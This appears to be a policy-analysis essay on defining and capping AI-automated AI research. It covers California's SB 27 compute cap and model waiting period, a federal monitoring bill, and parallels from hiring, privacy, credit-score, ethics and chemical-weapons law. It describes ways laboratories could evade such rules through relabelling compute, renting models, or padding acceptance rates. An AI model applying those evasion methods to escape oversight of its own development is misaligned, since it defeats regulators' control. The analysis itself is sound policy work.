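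A company can avoid even a broadly worded ban by moving its work abroad. Under ControlAI's draft, for example, work carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom is not an offence. Broad wording can also lead to absurd results. One reader proposed banning every AI system that its developer couldn't prove incapable of becoming dangerous, and another replied that by the same logic a glass of tap water would count as a nuclear weapon until somebody proved otherwise.

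A drafter who accepts the case for broad wording should use it in the power to stop a project and define crimes more narrowly. A tax authority can refund money it took by stretching its rules, and a minister can withdraw a mistaken suspension notice, but nobody can give back time spent in prison. In the United States, the vagueness doctrine is also strictest for criminal laws. ControlAI's draft includes a power to stop projects, but it also uses "to a substantial extent", with no further definition, in an offence that carries a life sentence.

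## California's Senate Bill 27 and other attempts to count automated AI research

California's Senate Bill 27 (SB 27), the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, measures computing power, so it mostly avoids the question of whether an AI's part in a project was "major" or "substantial". The bill would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers could use for research, and make them wait before using a new model to help build the next one. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as sponsors. Becker fears that self-improving AI could outgrow human control. "We have to be able to cap that, to throttle it back," he said, as quoted in Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026).

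Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe the bill's definitions in detail in *Analyzing SB 27*. They write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They want the bill to pass and advised the Secure AI Project on it, so their long list of its weaknesses deserves some weight.

### Which developers the bill covers

The strictest rules apply to a "very large frontier developer". A company qualifies if it has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including computing power and staff pay, and has trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations. Any foundation model (a general-purpose model that can support many products) trained with more than that many operations is a "frontier model".

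According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but he didn't name them. That is presumably his estimate of who meets the test today, because the definition contains neither a list nor a ranking. A ranking would always cover five companies, and a company could escape it by letting a rival overtake it. Under the spending test, the bill would cover a sixth developer as soon as it passed both figures. Khanna's planned federal bill focuses on four named companies, so it may not adapt as easily.

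Spending is a sensible measure because accountants already track it, and a graduate student can be sure of falling below $1 billion. But according to Lifland and colleagues, only research on models above 10^25 operations counts towards the billion. A company that spent $900 million on large models and $600 million on smaller ones would stay outside the definition. Because much research helps models of every size, a company also has some freedom to choose where to book the cost. Counting all AI research spending would remove that choice. The second condition would still exclude, for example, a maker of self-driving cars that had never trained a very large model.

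### A cap on a share of computing power

From 1 April 2027, a covered developer would have to keep frontier research and development below a fixed percentage of its computing power. The bill leaves the percentage blank for now. News reports describe a cap on computing power for self-improvement, but Lifland and colleagues describe a cap on computing power for frontier AI research in general, including training, experiments and running AI agents. If they are right, applying the cap doesn't require separating the AI's work from the engineers'. The treaty draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has the same advantage.

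Suppose the law caps research at 40 per cent of a laboratory's computing power, and a laboratory with 100 units a month uses 60 for research, 30 to serve customers and 10 for safety work. The laboratory can comply by cutting its research to 40 units, or by buying another 50 units and using them all to serve customers. In the second case, research still takes 60 units, which is 40 per cent of the new total of 150.

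The cap therefore limits the share of a laboratory's work that can be research, but sets no fixed limit on the amount. If the same laboratory later had 300 units, it could use 120 of them for research, twice as many as before the law, though that may still be fewer than it would have used without a cap.

A cap on the share used for research also favours developers with many customers. A smaller laboratory that uses 45 of its 50 units for research would have to cut that to 20, while a rival that uses 35 of its 100 units would not have to cut anything, although it does nearly as much research. According to *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the California bills, Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee who comments on AI policy, supports other parts of the bill but worries about fractional caps. These two problems are good reasons for that worry.

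The cap also affects automation only indirectly. Suppose the agents that write code and plan experiments use 5 of the first laboratory's 60 research units. The laboratory could give up 20 units of training and experiments and keep every agent. Research would slow down because the agents would have fewer results to work with, but AI might do a larger share of the remaining research.

### How relabelling changes the count

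The developer would report each month how much of its computing power went to risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If the cap uses the same three categories, the first laboratory, with 60 units of research, could get down to 40 without giving up any work.

The laboratory could start by relabeling some research as safety work, since much of what laboratories do makes a model both safer and more useful. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers teaches it to refuse dangerous requests and to follow ordinary instructions. If the laboratory moves 12 units of this training from "research" to "risk mitigation", its research falls from 60 units to 48.

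The rest can count as product use. Lifland and colleagues warn that a startup could do AI research with a large developer's models without the work counting towards the developer's cap. If the laboratory stops running 8 units of research agents itself, and a friendly startup rents the same agents to do the same experiments, those 8 units count as serving a customer.

| Units of computing power | Original labels | 12 units relabelled as safety | 8 more units rented to a startup |
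|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 60 | 48 | 40 |
| Risk mitigation | 10 | 22 | 22 |
| Serving customers | 30 | 30 | 38 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The laboratory now meets a 40 per cent cap without changing what its chips do. Its reported safety work has also more than doubled, which would help it meet a minimum for safety work if the state set one, as the bill would allow. Renting chips to a startup is harder than changing a label, since the laboratory needs a willing partner and has to get the results back. Lifland and colleagues worry most about the laboratory getting those results back.

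A drafter could make both moves harder. Computing that serves two purposes could count as research unless the developer proves that the results don't go into a commercial model. This burden of proof is reasonable because the developer has the records. Work by contractors, affiliates and anyone who shares results with the developer could also count towards the developer's total.

The bill also counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them, which gives companies another way to lower the figure. Suppose a laboratory has 100 identical chips, half for research and half for customers. The customer chips work with less precise numbers, which are often good enough for answering questions and let each chip perform four times as many operations per second. Research then takes 50 per cent of the total if the laboratory counts chips, but only 20 per cent (50 out of 250) if it counts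 operations. The law could avoid this by prescribing one method, such as hours of chip use, weighted by each chip's rated speed at a single level of precision.

### The waiting period for new models

The bill's second limit targets automated research more directly. It applies for a period after a developer last changes a frontier model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The bill leaves the length of this period blank too. During the period, the developer may train the model, evaluate it, serve it to customers or run it for safety and security. It may not use the model internally to automate frontier AI research, or use the model's output to materially improve the design or training of frontier AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called this a "waiting period".

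The delay might matter more as AI speeds up research. Suppose each model helps build the next one, and the work takes two months. Without a delay, the laboratory produces six generations a year. A three-month wait stretches each cycle to five months, which allows two or three generations. Now suppose AI speeds up the work until a generation takes only half a month. The laboratory would produce 24 generations a year without the delay, but only three or four with it. Lifland and colleagues like combining the delay with a cap because the cap slows research at once, while the delay does more after AI has taken over most of the work. The arithmetic exaggerates the effect, though, because a real laboratory would keep working with its older models while it waited.

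A waiting period is also easier to check than a degree of involvement, because a laboratory can record when it changed a model and when its staff began to use it. The period restarts with every change, so a laboratory that adjusts its model each week would need to set aside an unchanged copy until the period ends.

"Automate" is the hardest word to apply. The engineers in the earlier example have a coding model write most of their training code, and they approve each change themselves. If this counts as automating research, they must use an older model during the wait, but if it doesn't, a laboratory could describe most of its AI use as supervised help. "Materially" is a matter of degree, like "substantially", but it describes the improvement in the new system rather than the AI's share of the work. Lifland and colleagues think the definition is good but may be too vague to enforce.

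Lifland and colleagues worry more about the exemption for models trained with 10^25 operations or fewer. Training methods improve so quickly that they think a new model under this limit can probably already beat the larger but older models that would still be available under a delay of several months. A laboratory could therefore train a model just under the limit and use it for research the same day. The bill would do even less if companies could escape the cap in the same way. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

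Removing the size limit would do little harm. Size limits normally protect students and small firms, but the waiting period applies only to companies that already meet the billion-dollar test. The rule could then cover models of any size that such a company uses for frontier research.

Because a laboratory may serve customers immediately, a startup could use the laboratory's newest model for AI research months before the laboratory itself could. That may be tolerable while startups have little computing power of their own. A drafter who borrows the mechanism should at least forbid two large laboratories from renting each other's newest models.

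### Reports, checks and penalties

In the monthly documents, which the bill calls "frontier visibility reports", developers would have to cover computing power, describe what their frontier models can do, and publish surveys of their employees, including how much AI speeds up their work. The surveys come closest to measuring AI's contribution to research, but the bill sets no limit based on the answers. That is probably wise, because employees would have a reason to understate the speedup if they knew a high figure would trigger restrictions.

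As Lifland and colleagues point out, the requirement for independent evaluators to verify the reports starts only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Press coverage emphasises this verification. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit, and each company would choose its own counting method, decide which work to call research and report a result that no outsider had checked.

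California may be able to start sooner. Its existing law, SB 813, creates a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But checking how a company allocates its chips differs from assessing a model's dangers, and the sponsors of SB 27 were still working out the cost of evaluation when Becker announced the bill.

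Only the attorney general could enforce SB 27. A court could order a company to comply and fine it up to $1 million or a percentage of its global annual revenue, whichever is greater, for each day of each violation. The percentage, which is also blank, matters because a fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, which a company with tens of billions in revenue might accept as a cost of doing business. Lifland and colleagues fear that the penalties are too weak and note that none are criminal. Civil penalties are still the better choice for definitions this uncertain, because nobody should go to prison over an honest disagreement about whether a training run is safety work.

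### Letting an agency change the numbers

The legislature would fill in the first percentages, but the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) could then change them. Cal OES would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. From July 2027, it could also slow AI progress in other ways or require developers to devote a minimum share of computing power to safety. Mowshowitz reads these powers as broad enough to allow speed limits on AI progress and even absolute limits on capabilities.

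Before intervening, the office would have to find that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the office would also have to consider less burdensome options. This divides the burden of proof sensibly. The basic cap and waiting period apply without proof that a particular model is dangerous, while the state must justify any further intervention.

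The main argument for delegation is speed. A legislature can take most of a year to change a number, and better training methods can make a compute threshold obsolete in that time. The bill's drafters also can't yet know which percentage would slow research without stopping it, so the first one they choose will be partly a guess.

California's earlier AI bills show how hard it is to keep such a power in a bill. In 2024, proposed amendments to SB 1047 would have let a new state body update the definition of a "covered model" from 2027, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. An early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 AI transparency law, let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to another Assembly analysis. Lawmakers replaced that power with an annual report of recommendations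 to the legislature to meet opponents' concerns, according to a later Assembly analysis. Those powers concerned only who the law covered. SB 27 would let an agency make the much bigger decision of how much research the covered companies may do.

Opponents can reasonably object that a company planning a data centre years ahead can't work with a limit that may change every three months. Cal OES is also best known for coordinating the response to earthquakes and wildfires, so it would need to hire people who understand AI research. Under California case law, the legislature must settle the basic policy itself and give the agency adequate guidance. A range set in statute would help with the planning and legal problems, but not the hiring. For example, the law could let Cal OES set the cap between 30 and 60 per cent and leave anything outside that range to the legislature.

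### A moratorium and a monitoring bill

On the same day, Jerry McNerney, another Democratic state senator, introduced a bill to temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement. The bill is almost certainly SB 11, which Mowshowitz calls an "outright moratorium". KTVU describes the pause as part of a package that also includes human oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans.

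A moratorium depends on its definition far more than a cap does. Misclassifying a borderline experiment under SB 27 would slightly change the laboratory's percentage, but under a moratorium it would ban an experiment that should be lawful or allow a dangerous one. Khanna's planned ban uses the term "recursive self-improvement", which is too imprecise for this purpose because laboratories could easily avoid a narrow reading, and a broad one would cover the coding assistants that every leading laboratory uses. A moratorium with a sound definition would stop the research, however, while SB 27 would at best slow it.

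In Congress, Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, have introduced a bill that would only collect information. Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* sets out the three parts of their Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced models, would track how well AI systems can research and develop later models on their own.
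- Its evaluators could ask developers for internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of work completed without human review and the methods behind those estimates.
- Federal tests of a frontier model before its release would have to measure its ability to do AI research autonomously.

"Work completed without human review" is a promising measure because it concerns supervision, which people would lose if AI research escaped their control. But the figure depends on what a company counts, so the bill rightly calls for the method as well as the estimate. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes to a laboratory's code in a week and engineers read 300 of them. By number of changes, 70 per cent of the work had no human review. If the 300 were the difficult ones and would have taken a person most of the hours needed for all 1,000, the figure by hours might be only 20 per cent. If an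 engineer approved the other 700 with one click, the company might report zero.

The federal bill prohibits nothing, and the government can request figures only through its testing agreements with developers. A company without an agreement might therefore not have to report anything. Because the answers carry no consequences, companies gain less by distorting them. A year of honest estimates would help any legislature choose numbers for a law like SB 27, although supporters of that bill doubt that legislatures can wait that long.

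Whitesides and Harrigan were responding to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists. As Rep. George Whitesides describes it, the statement asked Washington to back international work on technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It did not ask for a slowdown now. A signatory could consistently support the monitoring bill and oppose both California bills, on the grounds that the tools don't exist yet or that a state shouldn't act alone.

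### The dispute over SB 27

Supporters of SB 27 argue that companies can't slow down by themselves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said at the bill's launch that AI companies know their work could be catastrophic but skip basic safety practices because they are "not willing to risk falling behind" (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). A law that binds all the leading developers would ease that fear, at least among the companies it covers. Several employees of those companies have welcomed the bill, including Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who supports it based on what he has heard, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who hopes Google will support it too.

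Some critics of AI regulation argue that it protects large companies from competition, and Mowshowitz expects them to say the same of SB 27. He replies that the bill would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, since its meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories. He is right about competition from smaller firms, which would face neither the cap nor the waiting period. His reply is weaker on competition among the large developers, because a cap on a share of computing power would help whichever one has the most customers.

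Mowshowitz also admits he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Newsweek reports that Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, also thinks it could begin in 2027. Someone who expects self-improvement much later has less reason to accept a rushed definition.

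Because of the same forecasts, Lifland and colleagues fear that the bill offers "too little slowdown, too late". They think that, on a quite optimistic view, it might gain about a year for safety research and for national or international rules. One of them sees a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by May 2027, a month after the cap would begin. Even the April date will be hard to meet. The legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January, and a California statute normally takes effect on 1 January of the following year. An earlier start generally requires an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

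Congress could also block the law. A bipartisan discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced the draft when Becker announced SB 27. Because a cap on research computing is a rule about developing models, the draft would probably suspend the cap and the waiting period until about 2030 if Congress passed it unchanged.

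## Laws that depend on how much an AI contributed to a decision

Unlike SB 27, some rules on hiring, lending and personal data apply only when software contributes enough to a decision about a person, and they use wording close to "substantially involved". New York City's law on hiring tools is the most useful example because it has applied to employers since 2023, and researchers and auditors have checked the results.

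### New York City's three situations

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that produces a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, which employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about hiring or promotion. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be. Employers that ignore these duties face penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

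The council left "substantially assist" undefined, so the job fell to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The department published two drafts and held a hearing on each, according to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). The final text, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, limits the phrase to three situations. The employer must do one of the following:

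1. rely solely on the tool's output, with no other factors considered;
2. give the output more weight than any other criterion;
3. use the output to overrule a conclusion that came from other factors, including a person's decision.

An article in the National Law Review concludes that the law probably covers a tool only if its output is the most significant factor or the only one. This is much narrower than the ordinary meaning of "assist". Someone who gives a colleague's advice the same weight as their own judgement would normally say the colleague had helped substantially.

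The department was stricter about what counts as a decision. An employer that uses a tool only to screen résumés still needs an audit, even if people make the final choice. Without that provision, almost any employer could have argued that it didn't need an audit because a person made the hiring decision after an interview.

Even so, an employer can avoid the rule through the weights it chooses. Suppose it marks candidates out of 100, with 40 points for an interview, 30 for a tool that ranks résumés and 30 for a tool that analyses video answers. The tools account for 60 of the points, but the employer also considers the interview, neither tool outweighs it, and no score overrules anybody's conclusion. If each tool's output is a separate criterion, as the wording suggests, the rule covers neither tool. An employer with one tool could avoid the rule by giving the tool and the interview 50 points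 each, since the tool would not outweigh the interview.

The third situation is also easy to avoid. If a recruiter sees the score before forming an opinion, there is no earlier conclusion to overrule, even though this is arguably when a score influences people most.

### What 391 employers published

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and other institutions, examined how employers used this freedom. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for the required documents as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its pages on two job sites. The 391 employers were a random sample from a list made up mainly of firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates.

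The researchers found 18 employers with a published audit and 13 with a notice to candidates, but only 11 with both. Some of the other employers had no jobs open in New York, but the results were nearly as low among the 267 employers with openings there, with 14 audits and 12 notices.

The researchers could not tell from these figures whether any particular employer had broken the law. An employer with no visible audit might not use a hiring tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool didn't "substantially assist" anyone. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it preferred to keep private. It might also have sent its notices by email or put the documents where the students didn't find them. The researchers called this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count only the employers that comply, because they can't tell which of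 the others the law covers.

The team also emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. This is the study's most direct evidence that employers used the definition to avoid the law, but it is weak, because few employers replied and one with no hiring software would honestly have given the same answer. Employers' public statements are stronger evidence. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not really covered. Several posted statements that they did not rely "solely" on such tools, apparently unaware that this rules out only the first of the three situations.

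The published audit results were also suspiciously good. Auditors calculate an "impact ratio", which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the study were below 0.8, although auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market have ratios that low. Some auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing bad results could help someone sue for discrimination, so an employer with bad results has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover it. If many employers do this, those that most need scrutiny are the least likely to have published audits.

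*Null Compliance* covered only the law's first few months, when some employers were presumably still catching up. But Gerchick and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every public audit up to early November 2024 and found only 44 reports, even though New York has many employers and surveys suggest that hiring software is common.

### A regulator that checked the volunteers

Weak enforcement could explain much of this, even if the definition played no part. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found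 at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published an audit. The department had taken their names from lists that researchers and campaigners had compiled. It was therefore checking how well companies complied after accepting that the law covered them, and could not catch a company that had wrongly decided the law did not cover it.

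The department told the Comptroller that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but under this law there would be little such evidence whether or not non-compliance was widespread. The department accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

*Null Compliance* says the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely tries it. The Comptroller's view seems more likely to be right, since the head of the department can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The same article describes a new commissioner who favors enforcement and has a bigger budget and more staff, and it advises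 companies to list their hiring tools. If the department demands records from employers that have published nothing, those records will provide the first good evidence of how many of these employers are actually outside the definition.

### California's test of the human reviewer

California's privacy rules set the threshold by what a person must do rather than by how much weight the software carries. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, substantial replacement means using the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement". A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.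 A clerk who accepts every output without reviewing it fails the second condition and perhaps all three, so the rules would still cover the technology.

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) first proposed a broader definition. The version in AGORA's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* also covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" a human decision. The agency dropped that phrase in 2025 after criticism. Some people still found the revised definition too broad, but the CPPA disagreed in its published replies.

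A business can therefore avoid these rules by involving a person properly, as another article in the National Law Review points out. Whether that is a loophole depends on the purpose of the law. If lawmakers want people to remain in charge of important decisions, a company that pays a competent reviewer to study each case has done what they intended. New York's law is worse in this respect because an employer can avoid it by changing the weights on a scoring sheet, which does not make the tool less biased.

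The three conditions would also improve some of the drafts on automated AI research. The manager who signs the agents' plan every Monday without reading it may keep a project outside ControlAI's draft, but would not count as involved under California's test. If an AI proposes a training method that nobody at the laboratory understands, nobody there can interpret its output, as the first condition requires, so reading and signing the proposal would not count as involvement. The test would get stricter as AI systems became harder for their supervisors to understand, which is when most supporters of these bills would want a stricter test.

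There is little evidence yet on how the test works, because businesses have until January 2027 to comply. Its weak point is probably that compliance is hard to prove. To "review and analyze" is mostly a mental activity, so a regulator will have to infer it from how long the reviewer spent, what they opened and how often they disagreed with the AI.

### Colorado's two thresholds

Colorado's 2024 AI Act set a lower threshold. It regulated AI systems that served as a "substantial factor" in "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs, housing and medical care, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The Act defined a substantial factor as something an AI system generates that assists in making the decision and is "capable of altering the outcome".

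Under this test, even a small weight is enough. Suppose an AI's score supplies 10 of the 100 points in a job application and the pass mark is 70. A candidate who gets 65 points from the human interviewers passes or fails depending on the AI's score. Colorado's law would have covered that tool, but New York's rule would not, because other criteria weigh far more. Nearly any score an employer uses could change some candidate's result, so the word "substantial" did little to narrow Colorado's law.

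Colorado's legislature postponed the state's AI Act to June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed its repeal on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, applies when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

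"Materially influence" does not seem to be a much higher threshold. The output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor that does something like rank, score or recommend, according to Particle News's *Colorado narrows AI law and replaces 2024 rules with decision focused framework*. The bigger change is in what companies must do once the law covers them. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* shows that the old requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes have gone. The new law mostly requires notices, documentation and certain rights for consumers. Developers must also keep compliance records for three years, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*.

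Colorado's combination of a low threshold and light duties is sensible. A low threshold catches many harmless uses, which is tolerable if the result is some paperwork but would be alarming in a criminal law such as ControlAI's draft. Colorado's new law also requires the state to write detailed rules, which the old law made optional, so the state will have to explain what the law's terms mean.

### A credit score that lenders nearly always follow

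Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to an applicant identified in court papers as OQ, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

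In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court was worried about a gap in the law. If only the lender's final act counted as a decision, SCHUFA, which calculated the score, would escape Article 22 of the GDPR because it didn't decide, and the lender might escape because its process wasn't solely automated. The lender also couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

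According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal journal, the court relied on the German court's description of lenders' behaviour, which was that they refused almost every applicant with a poor score. This kind of evidence is harder to alter than the weights in New York's test. An employer can say that a score counts for only 30 per cent of a decision, but that is hard to believe if the employer has rejected 990 of the last 1,000 people with low scores.

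Agreement with a score doesn't prove dependence on it. A careful loan officer will often reach the decision an accurate score supports without relying on the score, because some applicants plainly can't repay. A fair test would need some cases in which the officer decided before seeing the score. The court also gave no figure for "strongly". Following the score in "almost all cases" is enough, but a lender that follows it 80 per cent of the time can't tell from the judgment whether it meets the threshold.

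### "Personally and substantially"

American ethics law has long used the word "substantially" to describe people's involvement in decisions. Federal employees commit a crime if, in their official role, they take part "personally and substantially" in a matter they know will affect their own finances. For example, a procurement officer who owns shares in a company bidding for a contract must not take part in awarding it.

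Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), an employee's involvement is substantial only if it is significant to the matter, though it need not determine the outcome. Knowing about the matter or doing perfunctory or administrative work on it is not enough. The importance of the effort counts as well as the amount, so a series of peripheral tasks may be insubstantial, while "the single act of approving or participating in a critical step" may be substantial.

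An AI might write most of a model's routine code but make its most important contribution through a single suggestion. A count of lines or hours would give most weight to the code, while the ethics rule would give most weight to the suggestion. The ethics rule is probably right if the danger comes from AI systems discovering how to make better AI systems.

But the rule works partly because officials can easily avoid the hard cases. An employee who isn't sure whether a task would be "substantial" can ask an ethics official or leave the task to a colleague. The government loses very little, and few people need to know exactly what counts as substantial. A laboratory that uses AI for most of its coding can't so easily hand a month of experiments to someone else, so it would have a strong reason to find out exactly where the threshold is and stay just below it.

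### From one choice to thousands

The table compares the tests. The last column gives the most obvious way to avoid being covered by each law while still using the tool or, for the ethics rule, while keeping the conflicting interest.

| Law | Key words | What brings a case within the law | Way to stay outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, hiring | "substantially assist or replace" | The output is the only factor, outweighs every other one or overrules a conclusion | Give another factor equal weight |
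| California, privacy | "substantially replace" | No competent person with authority reviews the output | Pay for a proper review |
| Colorado, 2024 | "substantial factor" | The output could alter the outcome | Hardly any |
| Colorado, from 2027 | "materially influence" | The output is more than a trivial factor | Keep its role trivial |
| EU, after SCHUFA | "draws strongly" | The decision-maker nearly always follows the score | Depart from the score more often |
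| US ethics rule | "personally and substantially" | The person's part is significant | Leave the matter to a colleague |

All of these tests assume an identifiable decision, such as a recruiter rejecting a candidate, a bank refusing a loan or an official awarding a contract. But designing an AI model involves thousands of interdependent choices, from the architecture to the name of a variable. A drafter who copies one of these tests has to specify which choice it applies to.

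New York's rule can give opposite results depending on what counts as one decision, and its text provides no way to choose between them. Suppose a coding model writes 5,000 small functions for a new AI system and the engineers accept most of them unchanged. If each function is a separate decision, the laboratory has relied solely on the AI's output thousands of times, so the law covers it, even if every function is trivial. If the whole design is one decision, each function is one small factor among thousands and none outweighs all the others, so the law covers nothing, even if an AI wrote the entire system.

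The ethics rule works better because it treats a contract or an investigation as a single matter and then looks for critical steps within it. A drafter could similarly treat the development of one model as the matter and list its critical steps in the statute. People who know how laboratories work should choose that list. But the rule doesn't count peripheral tasks, which is risky here. Thousands of small improvements, none of them critical, might together make a model much more capable, and an AI that makes enough of them may end up having designed the model. Contracts don't carry this risk, because an official's peripheral work on a contract never adds up to awarding it.

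Applied to research, SCHUFA's test would be easy to distort, even though a laboratory's software can record how often engineers accept an AI's proposals. If people accept 98 of an AI's 100 proposals, the laboratory can have it generate another 100 that are obviously bad and reject them all. The acceptance rate falls to 49 per cent, but the same 98 changes go into the model. Hiring is harder to manipulate this way because an employer can't invent candidates. Engineers also send work back until they like it, so a record of final versions would show nearly complete agreement with the AI even if they had corrected it repeatedly.

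A regulator would also need a way to learn of violations. New York's system relied on complaints and received very few, although every rejected candidate had a reason to complain. An AI research project has no rejected candidates, and only the laboratory's own staff know how much the AI did, so a regulator that waited for complaints would depend on whistleblowers.

*Null Compliance* recommends removing most of the employer's discretion over whether the law applies by tying the law to the purpose of the tool. The law would cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result or how the developer built the system. The paper concedes that the current discretion may encourage employers to rely less on software, and one employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. But under the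 proposal, an outsider could establish whether the law applied by finding out what software an employer had bought, without having to reconstruct how anyone reached a decision.

The equivalent for AI research would drop "substantially" and cover every AI system that a very large developer uses to build or improve its models, regardless of how much the system contributed. Even a tool that corrects spelling in code comments would count. That scope would be absurd for a ban, but a duty to keep and report records would cost a billion-dollar laboratory little. If a laboratory reported no such use, an inspector could check whether that was true.

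## Drug, weapons and pathogen rules that cover broad classes

A law that defines what it covers by purpose doesn't require anyone to measure how much something contributed to a result. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 members, has used this approach since 1997, and it covers poisons that haven't been invented yet. Lawmakers dealing with new drugs and engineered pathogens also had to describe things that didn't exist. They tried defining them by similarity to known substances, chemical structure, effects and expected results, and some of these methods have held up in court much better than others.

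### Poisons without a permitted purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", according to the text published by the OPCW, which oversees the treaty. The exception applies only if the types and quantities of the chemicals fit those purposes, which include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. Diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion.

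Under this definition, chlorine used to disinfect water becomes a weapon when a militia puts it in barrel bombs. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* confirms that goods with peaceful uses count once someone intends them as weapons. Because people can easily lie about their intentions, the treaty adds the test of types and quantities. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Fundamental Provisions* describes it as an objective check against abuse of the intent test. For example, a laboratory could plausibly say it keeps a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but not five tonnes.

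The treaty also has lists of chemicals, called schedules, which set out what inspectors check. The text the OPCW (2019) circulated after the latest changes states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A poison missing from the lists is still illegal as a weapon, though it gets less scrutiny.

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, but the original schedules did not include them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control* (2022). In 2018, attackers in England used one to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. The general purpose criterion already covered the poison, so nobody had to argue about whether it was a chemical weapon. But governments did not have to declare Novichoks to inspectors as they did listed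 nerve agents.

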